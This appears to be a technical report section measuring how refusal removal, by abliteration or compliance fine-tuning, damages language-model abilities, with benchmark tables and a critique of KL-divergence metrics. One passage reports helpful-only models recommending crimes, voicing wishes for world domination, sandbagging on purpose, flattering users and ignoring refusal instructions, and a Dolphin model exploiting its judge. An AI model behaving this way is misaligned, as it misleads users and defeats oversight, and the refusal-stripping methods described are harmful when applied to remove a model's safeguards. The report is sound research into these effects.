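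Accumulating errors can explain why programming suffers, since one slip can break a program, but not why arithmetic didn't suffer in the same models. The original models in this study were very good at arithmetic, scoring 85% to 97% on GSM8K, so an edit may have had to do more harm before it changed an answer. That fits OLMo-2-32B, which began at 89% on GSM8K and only 44% on MBPP, but not Gemma-4-31B, which passed 92.7% of HumanEval before the control edit. Which ability is damaged first seems to depend on the model and the edit, so testing arithmetic alone would have missed the worst damage in the study.

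### Wrong answers and missing answers

Some of the apparent damage to arithmetic comes from how the answers are scored. Strict scoring of GSM8K accepts a number only if it follows a fixed marker, while flexible scoring takes the last number in the response. Strict scoring therefore counts a correct answer as wrong when the model omits the marker.

Abliterlitics used both rules. The original small Gemma scored 87.0% under strict scoring and 88.0% under flexible scoring. Two damaged copies with almost identical weights each scored 66.4% under strict scoring and 73.9% under flexible scoring. They therefore lost about 21 pp under the strict rule and 14 pp under the flexible one, so nearly a third of the strict loss came from formatting. A model that stops following a required format has lost a useful ability, but its arithmetic is better than its strict score suggests. Young used strict scoring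 in 2025, so formatting may also account for part of Yi-1.5-9B's large fall. The 2026 study used the flexible rule.

A missing answer is a different kind of failure. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 reasons in writing before it answers, and it can reason in circles until it reaches the token limit. *Gemma 4 12B Unified* therefore reports three figures for GSM8K, which are related as follows:

overall score = share answered × share right among those answered

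The original and three of the altered copies had these results:

| Model | Overall score | No answer | Right among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 7.6% | 88.7% |
| Copy A | 71.4% | 19.6% | 88.9% |
| Copy B | 66.9% | 24.0% | 88.0% |
| Copy C | 53.1% | 38.2% | 86.0% |

Copy B scored 15 pp below the original overall, but when it reached an answer, it was right almost as often. All 12 copies scored within 3 pp of the original on this "answered-only" measure. They differed much more in how often they reached an answer. Eight left 7% to 9% of the problems unanswered, much like the original, while the other four left 20% to 38%.

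The answered-only score, which the report's author calls the true measure of capability, is too generous to the copies that loop. The original answered 1,219 problems and Copy C only 815. If Copy C got stuck mainly on the harder problems, its 86% comes from an easier set. From the totals alone, the original could have answered anywhere from 71% to 100% of those 815 problems correctly. Copy C's real change on them could therefore be anything from a 14 pp fall to a 15 pp rise, so the apparent loss of 2.7 pp is not reliable. Comparing the models only on problems that both answered would be fairer, but would still leave out the problems on which one of them got stuck.

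The answered-only score is useful for diagnosis because it suggests that the edit disrupted the model's ability to stop reasoning more than its arithmetic. But users get no answer when the model loops, so the overall score better reflects how useful the model is.

Testing errors can also cause empty responses. In the first attempt at this GSM8K test, 92% of the responses were empty because the worked examples in the prompt sent the model into loops and a badly chosen stopping rule cut off its reasoning. In the comparison of the smaller Gemma, 108 of the original's 400 responses to HarmBench were empty because of connection errors that the server did not report. The tester found and corrected both problems, but anyone who looked only at the scores could have mistaken them for damage to the model, or for a flaw in the original that the edit had fixed.

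### Coherence in longer responses

A coherent response is readable, stays on its subject and comes to an end. The automatic checks in these studies test only some aspects of coherence. Degenerate responses were rare in Young's 2026 study, but its check would have passed a fluent answer that contradicted itself.

The study also limited responses to the refusal prompts to 512 tokens, so it could not have caught a model that began to repeat itself at token 600. If a model had a one-in-100,000 chance of getting stuck in repetition at each token, it would get stuck in about 0.5% of 512-token responses, which is within the range that Young observed, but in about 8% of 8,000-token responses. The true risk probably varies within a response, so these figures show only how little a short test can reveal about long responses.

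Incoherence depends on the kind of request as well as the length. In the comparison of the smaller Gemma, no model left a GSM8K problem blank or answered one incoherently. But the most damaged copy gave 24 empty responses to the 400 HarmBench requests and reached the length limit on 39, while the original did neither.

Multiple-choice tests reveal even less about coherence, since the model writes almost nothing. In the hobbyist comparisons, reasoning was switched off and a program checked which of the listed answers the model rated most probable. The small Gemma scored 44% on MMLU-Pro this way, compared with about 69% in Google's own tests, where it could reason first. The method can still detect lost knowledge, but few people would use the model this way.

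Young notes that the 2025 comparison did not test long documents, long conversations or extended use, and neither did the later comparisons. These are common uses for an edited model. Someone writing a novel with one, for example, needs it to remember characters and avoid repeating itself over tens of thousands of words. The published benchmark scores are weak evidence of whether it can.

### Claims that editing improves a model

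Some makers and testers of edited models report that removing refusals improved the models. Abliterlitics states that 15 of its 23 edited copies beat the original on GSM8K, though its results show 16. The largest gain was about 2 percentage points. The explanation offered is that abliteration shortens the model's reasoning. But half of those 16 copies, including the one with the largest gain, wrote longer responses on average than the original. The recorded lengths may leave out hidden reasoning, in which case they aren't evidence for or against the explanation.

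All 16 gains were measured against a single run of the original model, which had a standard error of 0.9 pp. If that run had scored one point too low by chance, every copy's gain would be overstated by one point, and only seven of the 16 would still be ahead after correcting for it. Two of the 16 copies had not been abliterated. Testing the claim properly would require running the original several times and comparing the results problem by problem.

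In the same comparison, 22 of the 23 copies scored below the original on IFEval, and the other tied with it. A lucky run of the original could explain some of the smaller declines, but not the losses of 9 to 15 percentage points among the worst copies. Anyone who cites the GSM8K results as proof that editing helps should give these declines the same weight.

Supporters of norm-preserving edits hope for good results because these edits restore each row of weights to its original size. Deleting a direction otherwise shrinks some of the model's weights, which changes the strength of its internal signals. The two identical copies of the small Gemma, made with a norm-preserving edit, scored 0.9 and 1.4 pp above the original on GSM8K. Because the copies are identical, the gap between their gains is noise, and the gains themselves are not much larger than that gap. A similar edit of the larger Gemma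 by one of the same makers lowered its overall GSM8K score by 0.6 pp.

Young applied a norm-preserving edit to all ten original models in the 2026 study. The models' mean changes over the five tests ranged from −1.4 to +0.4 pp and averaged −0.3 pp. The plainest form of deletion averaged −0.4 pp. These results give no sign that norm preservation makes a model more capable or even reduces the damage. It may still remove refusals more effectively, because models refused 21% of the harmful prompts after the norm-preserving edits and 52% after plain deletion, with about the same change in test scores. Young's version also adjusts the refusal direction before removing it, so that step may explain the lower refusal rate.

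A score can also rise simply because the edited model attempts questions that the original refused, as on the UEI Leaderboard. Testers could check for this by counting refusals on the ordinary benchmarks as well as the harmful prompts.

### What it means to keep 95% of a score

Companies that sell access to edited models have a reason to present the losses from editing as small. One of them claims in *Does abliteration ruin model quality?* (2026) that models keep more than 95% of their benchmark scores when abliteration is "applied correctly". It names four tests (MMLU, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and HumanEval) but gives no scores, models or numbers of questions. The phrase "applied correctly" also makes the claim very hard to disprove, because the company could blame any larger loss on a badly done edit.

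Retention is the edited model's score divided by the original's. A model that falls from 90% to 85.5% retains 95% of its score, but its errors rise by 45%, from 10 to 14.5 per 100 questions. Someone who has to find and correct those errors would notice the increase long before the 5% drop in score.

Retention also understates the loss on multiple-choice tests, because a model that knows nothing can score 25% by guessing among four options. If the original model scores 60% and the edited model 57%, retention is 95%. After subtracting the 25 points available from guessing, the score falls from 35 points to 32, and retention is only 91%.

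The choice of tests can hide much larger losses. In Young's 2025 comparison, Yi-1.5-9B kept 98% of its scores on both MMLU and HellaSwag after its worst edit, but only 73% of its score on GSM8K, an arithmetic test. The company's list includes MMLU and HellaSwag but no arithmetic test, so this model could have passed both of the listed tests that Young ran despite losing more than a quarter of its arithmetic score.

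Averages can also hide losses on individual tests. One copy of the larger Gemma lost 16.9 pp on a sarcasm-detection test but only 0.9 pp on average across the everyday reasoning tests. In Young's 2026 study, 41 of the 42 edited models kept more than 95% of their mean score over the five tests, so the company's figure is plausible as an average. But those 41 include an edit of Gemma-4-31B that kept 97% of its mean score while failing 29% more of the MBPP programming problems. Someone choosing that model to write code would need to see its score on each test.

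## What fine-tuning for compliance costs

Unlike abliteration, compliance fine-tuning can teach a model new skills while it damages old ones, so a single score may hide two opposite effects. Suppose one model loses 6 percentage points on an arithmetic test because it has forgotten some of its earlier training, but gains 5 points because its new examples include good worked solutions. Another loses 1 point and gains nothing. Both score 1 point below their originals, but the first has changed far more and may do much worse on a subject that its new examples left out.

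### How training overwrites earlier skills

During training, a program measures how badly the model predicts the example answers, a number known as the loss. It then computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. The same step affects tasks that the examples don't include. If g_new is the gradient for the new examples, g_old the gradient for an earlier skill and η the size of the step, then for small steps

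change in old loss ≈ −η × (g_old · g_new)

In a model with only two weights and g_new = (2, 1), if g_old is (1, 1), the dot product is 3 and the step improves the old skill too. If g_old is (−1, 1), the dot product is −1 and the step makes the old skill slightly worse. The program doesn't correct for this because it measures the loss only on the new examples. Over many steps the damage can add up until the model loses the skill, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Keeping the weights close to their original values only partly prevents this, because the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

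Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe a severe case in *TamperBench*. They trained eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on question-and-answer data intended to make refusals harder to remove. Scores on MMLU-Pro fell from about 40% to 8%, below the 10% expected from guessing on its ten-option questions. One model kept repeating the answer to a worked example in the prompt instead of answering the question. When the researchers removed the worked examples, a fifth of its answers contained phrases from the instructions for rewriting the training data. Training on the same data without the rewriting lowered the score to 3%, so the defence itself did not cause the drop. Compliance data can overwrite skills in the same way, even though it is used for the opposite purpose.

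### The same models, trained and edited

According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Qi and colleagues and Lermen and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning could undo the safety training of chat models, including one with 70 billion parameters. The toolkit's own experiments compare fine-tuning with abliteration on the same original models. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku then judged the quality of each model's answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. In the table, compliance is the share of dangerous biology requests that a model answered.

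| Model | Quality, original | Quality, abliterated | Quality, fine-tuned | Compliance, abliterated | Compliance, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80% | 81% | 58% | 67% | 58% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 89% | 87% | 74% | 85% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 92% | 70% | 98% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96% | 95% | 85% | 100% | 81% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97% | 98% | 84% | 99% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 87% | 82% | 69% | 92% | 79% |
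| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 93% | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95% | 94% | 88% | 100% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 97% | 89% | 98% | 92% |

Across these nine models, quality fell by an average of 13.6 percentage points after fine-tuning and 0.9 after abliteration. Every fine-tuned model complied less often than its abliterated counterpart, so more thorough removal of refusals can't explain the larger drop in quality after fine-tuning.

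The fine-tuned models kept their knowledge. Their scores on a multiple-choice biology test all stayed within 1 pp of the originals. That test uses the answer letter the model rates most probable, so the model doesn't have to write anything. The training seems to have changed how the models wrote, possibly because they picked up a habit from the example answers. All three examples printed in the paper contain an agreement to help followed by a request for more details, and a model that responded this way would do badly at trivia.

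The researchers also fine-tuned the same models on 1,000 examples with safe answers, many of them outright refusals, which helps separate the effect of the example answers from the effect of losing refusals. Quality fell by 11.4 pp on average, nearly as much as after training on the harmful examples. This training also weakened refusals in most of the models. Llama-3.1-8B went from answering almost none of the dangerous biology requests to answering 86%. But Qwen2.5-1.5B's quality fell from 87% to 71% while its compliance rose only from 75% to 78%, so losing refusals can't explain much of that fall. Abliteration also removed nearly all refusals from several models with almost no loss of quality. The most likely cause of the quality loss is therefore that the models learned to imitate mediocre answers.

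The two largest Qwen models also lost some knowledge after training on the 1,000 examples. On a multiple-choice cybersecurity test, the 72-billion-parameter model's score fell from 63% to 54% and the 32-billion-parameter model's from 61% to 53%. After the much shorter training on 51 examples, each score had fallen by only 1 percentage point.

### Keeping the best of many attempts

The cost of fine-tuning may depend on the settings used, so Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings for most pairings of 21 models with nine kinds of tampering. Eight of the nine were forms of fine-tuning on 1,350 examples, and none was abliteration. For each pairing, they kept the run with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that lost no more than a tenth of the model's original MMLU-Pro score. StrongREJECT measures how specific and convincing a model's answers to harmful requests are. Every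 model scored above 0.74 out of 1 on it after at least one kind of tampering.

This shows that someone who trains many copies and tests them all can usually find one that is willing to answer and still capable. It doesn't show how much capability fine-tuning usually removes, because the researchers excluded the runs that lost too much. When they dropped that limit and kept the run with the highest StrongREJECT score, full fine-tuning took Qwen3-8B from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. Guessing alone scores 10%, so the model went from 49 points above chance to 8. A hobbyist who trains one copy and checks only whether it refuses could publish a model this damaged without noticing.

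The damage was usually broad. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least 10% too in 79% to 89% of cases. Scores on MBPP, the set of short Python programs, also tended to fall, but by less, and scores on a biology research test were unrelated to those on MMLU-Pro. A maker who published only the MBPP score or only the biology score could therefore miss most of the loss.

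Fine-tuning improved some models. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, often continue a user's request instead of answering it. The researchers read ten responses from each of several models before and after training on harmful examples. Mistral's seven-billion-parameter base model gave five direct replies and four incoherent ones before training, and nine direct replies and no incoherent ones afterwards. Ten responses is a very small sample, but the change is unsurprising, since the training examples were all questions followed by answers. A higher StrongREJECT score after fine-tuning may therefore partly reflect the model learning to hold a conversation.

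### Changes in character

Ability tests miss changes in how a model treats people or describes its own aims. Researchers in two AI safety fellowships, MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, looked for such changes in helpful-only models, which are trained to comply with every request. Safety researchers need these models because an ordinary model may refuse to take part in a test of dangerous abilities. The study covered helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5; Jinx, a helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B; and an abliterated Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

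When asked eight open-ended questions, Jinx sometimes recommended crimes or expressed a wish for world domination. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to bad behaviour in unrelated situations. Sonnet 4 showed it much more rarely, generally by expressing a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. Most of the models endorsed delusions that users described. They also kept helping with harmful requests when the system prompt told them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts. When given a goal that a good arithmetic score would obstruct, the fine-tuned Opus 4.5 deliberately underperformed much more often than the ordinary version.

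Some of these models weren't fully compliant. Sonnet 4.5 still refused many harmful requests, and both it and Jinx often disowned a harmful answer when the user later asked about it.

Nobody has published how most of these models were trained, so their faults might have come from something other than compliance training. The researchers therefore trained Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to comply with harmful prompts. They used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and added mathematics problems to preserve general ability. Many of the same faults appeared. These three models showed some misalignment, which generally grew during training, and they very often expressed regret, flattered users and ignored instructions to refuse.

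As a control, the researchers replaced the compliance examples with the same amount of harmless data. These models rarely complied with harmful requests and did not become egregiously misaligned, which is good evidence that the compliance examples caused both problems. This seems to conflict with the toolkit's result for Llama-3.1-8B, whose refusals largely disappeared after training on safe answers. But the models and data were different, and harmless fine-tuning may weaken refusals in some models and not in others.

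The wording of the example answers also affects how misaligned a model becomes. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on answers that three different models gave to the same prompts, keeping only those a judge had labelled harmful. The amount of misalignment still depended on which model had written the answers. In a more informal week-long test, another researcher found much less misalignment after training on plain, neutral answers than on eager or obedient ones. If that holds up, two fine-tuned models with the same refusal rate could differ greatly in character because of the tone of their examples.

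The clearest figures concern political censorship. With reasoning switched on, the original Qwen3.5-35B-A3B refused 21% of questions on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and gave answers favouring the party to 72.5%. The abliterated copy refused none, so it would look like a complete success if only refusals were counted, but it gave answers favouring the party to 96.5%. Jinx refused 5% and gave such answers to 50%, but there is no matching figure for its original. The Qwen models that the researchers fine-tuned became less censored, even in Chinese, although all the training was in English and the basic version included nothing about censorship.

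Some of these faults can be reduced. The researchers wrote a description of a coherent helpful-only character and trained models on questions about it. One version also trained them on synthetic documents based on the description. The models became less misaligned, seldom expressed regret and were better at obeying a system prompt that told them to refuse. They still often endorsed delusions, and the version trained on documents underperformed on purpose more often than before, occasionally even when given no goal. Helpful-only training also made models less warm, and many answered a bereaved user's practical question without mentioning the bereavement.

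Further training can make a compliant model more misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a misalignment score of 7% for OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o before any further fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on some datasets, including harmless answers written by people, raised the score to as much as three times that, while the model stayed coherent. The cause is unknown and the effect may be specific to that model, but it is a reason to retest a compliant model's behaviour after any further training, including training meant to repair it.

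### What the makers of Dolphin publish

Most people who download a compliance fine-tune get it from a hobbyist or a small company. *What does abliteration actually cost* traces uncensored models on Hugging Face back to at least 2023, when Eric Hartford released one trained on data without refusals. Hartford later helped make the Dolphin family of models. According to an early model card, Cognitive Computations, the group behind Dolphin, trained a model called WizardLM after deleting answers that contained "alignment / moralizing". *Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3 8b* describes data filtered "to remove alignment and bias". Deleting a whole answer because it contains a lecture also deletes any useful content in it.

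A model trained on filtered data may still refuse requests. According to *WizardLM 33B V1.0 Uncensored*, no version is truly uncensored, because the underlying LLaMA model has ethical beliefs of its own. The fellowship researchers also found that some base models refused harmful requests after being trained only on harmless mathematics, although none of the training examples had taught them to refuse.

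That WizardLM model is the closest the family has come to a controlled experiment, because it is an existing model, WizardLM-30B-V1.0, retrained on filtered data. Its published scores include 63.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions, and 83.8% on HellaSwag. Running the same tests on WizardLM-30B-V1.0 would show the combined effect of removing the filtered answers and training on fewer examples. Separating the two effects would require a third model, trained on the original data with the same number of answers deleted at random.

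Later Dolphin models are harder to compare with anything. Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B* started from Meta's base model and went through the group's own training in coding, mathematics and general assistance. Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B started from the same base but had different training, so a gap between the two would reflect every difference in their data, not only the missing refusals. The card lists the group's own evaluations as still to be determined and gives these results from Hugging Face's leaderboard:

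| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| IFEval | 76.2% |
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 27.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 22.1% |
| MATH, hardest level | 10.5% |
| MuSR (reasoning over long stories) | 9.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.4% |

The leaderboard rescales its multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as zero, which is why the GPQA score can be below the 25% that guessing should earn on a test with four options per question. On the same scale, an MMLU-Pro score of 22.1% corresponds to about 30% of questions answered correctly. Anyone who compared the 22.1% with an unscaled MMLU-Pro score for Meta's version would blame fine-tuning for a drop caused by the rescaling. Similarly, *Dolphin 2.9.3 Mistral Nemo 12b* reports 5.4% on hard mathematics problems, which may reflect the training, the underlying model or both.

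dphn's *Dolphin X1 8B* does have an obvious original, since its makers fine-tuned Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B to remove its refusals while keeping or improving its abilities. The makers say of two other models, in dphn's *Dolphin X1 405B* and dphn's *Dolphin X1 Trinity Nano*, that refusals fell "without compromising performance". Checking whether any of the three kept its abilities would take scores for both the altered model and its original, on the same prompts and under the same scoring rules.

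The same makers also published a failed attempt, dphn's *Dolphin Xgen RL*. They used reinforcement learning with a judge model to try to loosen a nine-billion-parameter model's restrictions. The model's tone changed unexpectedly, and they concluded that it had learned to exploit the judge. They released it as a research artifact and warned that it is not an uncensored model.

### Comparing the methods at equal refusal rates

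A fair comparison of fine-tuning and abliteration would apply each method to a copy of the same model and bring both copies to the same refusal rate before measuring their abilities. Otherwise one copy may score higher only because it has changed less. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* applies both methods to the same models but does not match their refusal rates, and Hossain and colleagues did not test abliteration. The closest match is the toolkit's Qwen2.5-7B, which complied with 98% of the biology requests after fine-tuning and 99% after abliteration. The fine-tuned copy scored 88% for quality and the abliterated copy scored 93%. With only 100 trivia questions, the standard error of that difference is about 4 percentage points, so chance could explain it.

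The missing match matters less for the toolkit's nine models as a group, because the fine-tuned copies were both worse at the trivia questions and less compliant than the abliterated ones. Abliteration was the better method there. But the researchers used only one set of 51 examples for fine-tuning, and the TamperBench search shows how much the settings can change the outcome. Better examples and many test runs might produce a fine-tuned model that beats both the abliterated copy and the original.

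Even then, a high score would not show that removing the refusals had done no harm. Testing for harm would require another copy of the original, trained for just as long on equally good answers but with its refusals kept. Comparing this copy with the original would show what the model had gained or lost from the new data, and comparing it with the compliant copy would show how much removing the refusals had lowered the score.

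## Distance from the original model as a sign of damage

Benchmarks are too slow for comparing many candidate edits. According to Young's 2025 comparison, a full benchmark run for one seven-billion-parameter model takes 4 to 6 hours on a graphics card, or 400 to 600 hours for a hundred candidates. Abliteration programs instead measure how far each candidate's predictions have moved from the original model's, which requires no answer key and very little computing. Young's comparison treats this distance as a measure of "collateral damage", on the reasoning that an edit aimed at refusals should leave predictions on harmless prompts unchanged.

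### KL divergence

The usual measure of distance is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. If the original gives token i the probability P(i) and the edited model gives it Q(i), then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i) / Q(i))

The sum runs over all tokens, and the result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and it rises as the edited model gives less probability to tokens that were likely under the original.

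Suppose a question has two options, and an edit lowers the probability of the right one from 0.55 to 0.45. Then

D = 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.45) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.55) ≈ 0.02 nats

The edited model is now more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one, yet Young's 2025 comparison counts any divergence below 0.1 as excellent preservation. If the probability had fallen from 0.99 to 0.90 instead, the divergence would be about 0.07, more than three times as large, and the model would still give the right answer. Whether an answer changes depends on how close the original model was to giving a different one, which the divergence doesn't measure.

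The measure has a better justification in research on compression, where engineers shrink a model and want it to behave exactly as before. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) tested six compression schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most 2%, even though up to 13.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong, because the switches largely cancelled out. The paper therefore recommended reporting distance as well as accuracy. On MMLU, KL divergence and the share of switched answers had a rank correlation of 0.981. Answers switched most often when the top two options were nearly tied.

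Any distance from the original is a fault in a compressed model, because compression is meant to produce a copy. But refusal removal is supposed to change some responses, so testers measure the distance only on harmless prompts. Even on those prompts, a changed prediction may be a synonym or an improvement rather than damage.

In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) used 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models to work out how many predictions change at a given divergence. For small divergences, the share of positions at which the preferred token changed grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, so cutting the divergence to a hundredth cuts the changes only to about a tenth. The two-option question follows the same pattern. A fall from 0.55 to 0.50 gives 0.005 nats, and a fall twice as large gives four times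 as much, 0.020.

The conversion also varied about fourfold between models and texts. At 0.04 nats, the preferred token would change at about 3% of positions in one case and 11% in another, so a single threshold can't mean the same thing for every model. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, matched the share of changed tokens almost one for one. Felicio didn't test abliteration, but nine unrelated kinds of disturbance gave similar results, so thresholds probably have the same problem there.

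### The first token and the whole answer

The abliteration program Heretic measures KL divergence only on the first token of each response, averaged over 100 everyday harmless instructions. That token can show whether a model is about to apologise and decline, but it is a much weaker sign of whether the model can finish a calculation, since many good and bad answers start with the same word.

Teacher-forced divergence covers the whole response. The original model first writes its answers. The tester then feeds those answers to both models one token at a time and records the probability that each model gives to the next token. Young's 2026 study averages the differences over all T tokens:

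teacher-forced divergence = (1/T) × Σ [ln P(yₜ) − ln Q(yₜ)]

Here yₜ is the token that the original model generated at step t. Because the formula uses only these tokens, it is closely related to KL divergence but not identical to it. Felicio computes the full KL divergence at every step. The first-token measure can miss changes later in an answer. Suppose an edited model matches the original exactly on nine tokens of a ten-token answer, including the first, and halves the probability of the remaining token. Its first-token divergence is zero, but its teacher-forced divergence is ln(2)/10, or about 0.07.

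Young measured teacher-forced divergence on 350 harmless prompts that the search for edits had not used. Many of these resemble harmful requests, and the original models refused between 4% and 22% of them. If an edited model now answers a prompt that the original refused, it will give the old refusal a low probability. This adds to its measured distance, even though most users would welcome the change. Refusals tend to be short, so they probably have little effect on an average over tokens.

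Teacher forcing can also miss a serious kind of damage. The edited model always works from the original's text instead of its own, so it can't drift off topic or get stuck in a loop. Some of the altered Gemma copies that failed to finish their arithmetic might have looked quite close to the original on this measure.

### What the two measures predicted

Young compared both measures with the change in average score on five ability tests across 56 edited models. First-token divergence had almost no relationship with the change in ability (rank correlation −0.03). Teacher-forced divergence had a moderate one (−0.48), so models further from their originals by this measure tended to lose more ability. The two rankings shared about a quarter of their variation.

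The comparison is a somewhat unfair test of first-token divergence, because Young selected only models with a value of 0.1 or less. A measure that works over a wide range often looks useless within a narrow one, just as height predicts little among professional basketball players. Still, the result shows that someone choosing between edits within the permitted range can't use first-token divergence to tell which did less damage.

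The measures can disagree widely, as they do for five of the edited models. The control edits are versions of the norm-preserving edit, adjusted for the way these models rescale their internal signals.

| Edited model | First-token divergence | Teacher-forced divergence | Mean change in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, norm-preserving | 0.069 | 0.007 | −0.5 pp |
| Gemma-4-31B, control | 0.061 | 0.128 | −21.4 pp |
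| Gemma-4-31B, fitted | 0.085 | 0.279 | −2.2 pp |
| OLMo-2-32B, fitted | 0.049 | 0.055 | −4.2 pp |
| OLMo-2-32B, control | 0.085 | 0.196 | −8.1 pp |

The two control edits did the most damage in the study, yet both were within the limit on first-token divergence. The Gemma control lost 53 percentage points on HumanEval, but its first-token divergence from the original model was slightly lower than that of the norm-preserving edit, which did almost no harm. Teacher-forced divergence was about 18 times as high for the Gemma control as for the norm-preserving edit.

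But teacher-forced divergence is a poor sign of damage elsewhere in the table. The fitted edit of Gemma had the highest divergence of any edited model in the main study but lost only about 2 percentage points, while the fitted edit of OLMo had one fifth the divergence and lost twice as much. The four public copies that refused less than Young's own edits and kept their abilities also had fairly high divergence, from 0.085 to 0.151. A large distance from the original can reflect a more thorough removal of refusals or a new style of answering.

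Young's 2025 comparison covered a much wider range of first-token divergence, from 0.043 to 1.646 across eight models edited with Heretic. The three with scores from both before and after the edit compare as follows:

| Model | First-token divergence | Change on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.043 | −4.5 pp |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.248 | −18.8 pp |
| Mistral-7B | 0.317 | −0.2 pp |

Of the three models benchmarked, the one that had moved furthest from its original lost the least performance. DeepSeek-7B, which the comparison describes as excellently preserved because of its low divergence, lost more than 4 percentage points in arithmetic. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the two with divergences above 1.6, which would have tested the measure best, were not benchmarked.

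The models that had diverged more from the original did tend to have more refusals left, with a correlation of 0.87 across the eight models. Without the two extreme models, however, the correlation falls to about 0.3.

Carleo and colleagues found divergences of 1.39 to 1.57 for their three abliterated coding models. In a 2025 comparison, Young treated any divergence above 1.0 as a sign of a significant shift, yet Carleo and colleagues' two larger models still succeeded at about 90% of tasks. The two studies used different programs and prompts, so their figures may not be on the same scale. Carleo and colleagues inferred from the similar values that the edits had disturbed all three model sizes to a similar degree. Felicio's results make that doubtful, because models with the same divergence can differ greatly in how many of their predictions changed.

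### From a small divergence to an intact model

A model page that offers a low divergence as proof of quality relies on an argument with four premises:

1. On a set of harmless prompts, the edited model's first-token predictions are close to the original's.
2. Models that agree on the first token also agree on the rest of the answer.
3. Models that agree on these prompts also agree on other tasks.
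4. Models whose predictions are close on average give equally good answers.

If all four claims were true, a small first-token divergence would show that the model was intact. The claim about first-token predictions is a measurement and is usually sound, though software problems can distort it. When Young first re-measured five edited copies of Gemma-2-27B, their divergences were between 0.40 and 0.49, because a missing setting had made the computer process the copies differently from the original. After the setting was restored, with the weights unchanged, the divergences fell to between 0.07 and 0.11.

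The argument fails because divergence on the first token does not reliably predict divergence over the rest of the answer. Two Gemma edits had similar first-token divergences, 0.061 and 0.069, but only one stayed close to the original model's full answers.

Measuring the whole answer avoids that step but not the other two. The harmless prompts don't cover every ability. OLMo with the fitted edit scored 13 percentage points lower on short Python programs, though it stayed fairly close to the original on the 350 prompts. A model can also diverge little on those prompts and still become more or less truthful.

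The average divergence per token can also mislead, because small differences add up over a long answer. Suppose that at every step an edited model gives a 5% chance to some token that the original would never choose, and shrinks all the other probabilities in proportion. The divergence is −ln(0.95), or about 0.05 nats per token. If the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, 99.4% of 100-token answers will contain at least one such token. If it always picks the most probable token, none will. The same small divergence is therefore compatible with a model that makes errors in almost every long answer and with one that behaves exactly like the original.

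### Screening out gross damage

Developers of abliteration programs can reply that they need the measure only to discard hopeless candidates before spending hours on proper tests, not to prove a model intact. A first-token divergence of 3 nats means that, where the original was certain of its first token, the edited model would typically give that token a probability of about 5%. A model that has changed this much on everyday harmless instructions is unlikely to be a clean edit.

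This is a good reason to use the measure, and Felicio's results support it in an extreme case, where compressing each weight to two bits changed the preferred token at 94% to 100% of positions. In Young's 2026 study, deleting a direction from Gemma-4-31B reduced refusals on the search prompts only in candidates with divergences above 3, so the divergence limit rejected all of those candidates.

It is less certain how well the screen works, because nobody in these studies ran ability tests on the rejected candidates. Some of them may have been usable, as Carleo and colleagues' coding models were. A strict limit can also reject better edits, since a candidate just above it might refuse far less and reason just as well. The screen catches only one kind of failure, and it let through the control edit that ruined Gemma's ability to program.

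### When a program minimises the measure

Heretic searches for edits with low first-token divergence and few refusals by keyword count, so both figures are weaker evidence about the edit it selects, partly because a candidate can score well by luck. Suppose a hundred candidates are equally damaging, with a true average divergence of 0.10, but the choice of prompts makes their measured values vary with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest measured value will typically be about 0.05. A program that selects that candidate will report about half its true divergence, although the edit is no better than the others.

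Measuring the winner again on the same prompts doesn't correct this, because a result that was lucky on those prompts would repeat. Young remeasured 46 finished models this way, and the typical change was only 0.0003 nats, which shows that the measurement is repeatable but doesn't rule out luck. Checking for luck requires new prompts, which Young used for refusals. The editing method with the fewest refusals on the search prompts also had the fewest on new prompts in only 7 of 12 comparisons.

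An edit can have a low first-token divergence because it does little harm, or because its harm begins at the second token or later. Optimising only for low first-token divergence doesn't separate these cases, so it may favour edits that do their damage later. This could explain how the Gemma control passed, although Young didn't test that.

Teacher-forced divergence may have predicted ability better partly because no program had minimised it. Young suggests repeating the choice among candidate edits with a limit on whole-answer divergence and refusal labels from a judge model. That would probably produce better models, but whole-answer divergence would then be a target as well, so a buyer comparing two edited models would need results on prompts and ability tests that were not used to choose either one.

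## Changes in truthfulness, judgement and bias

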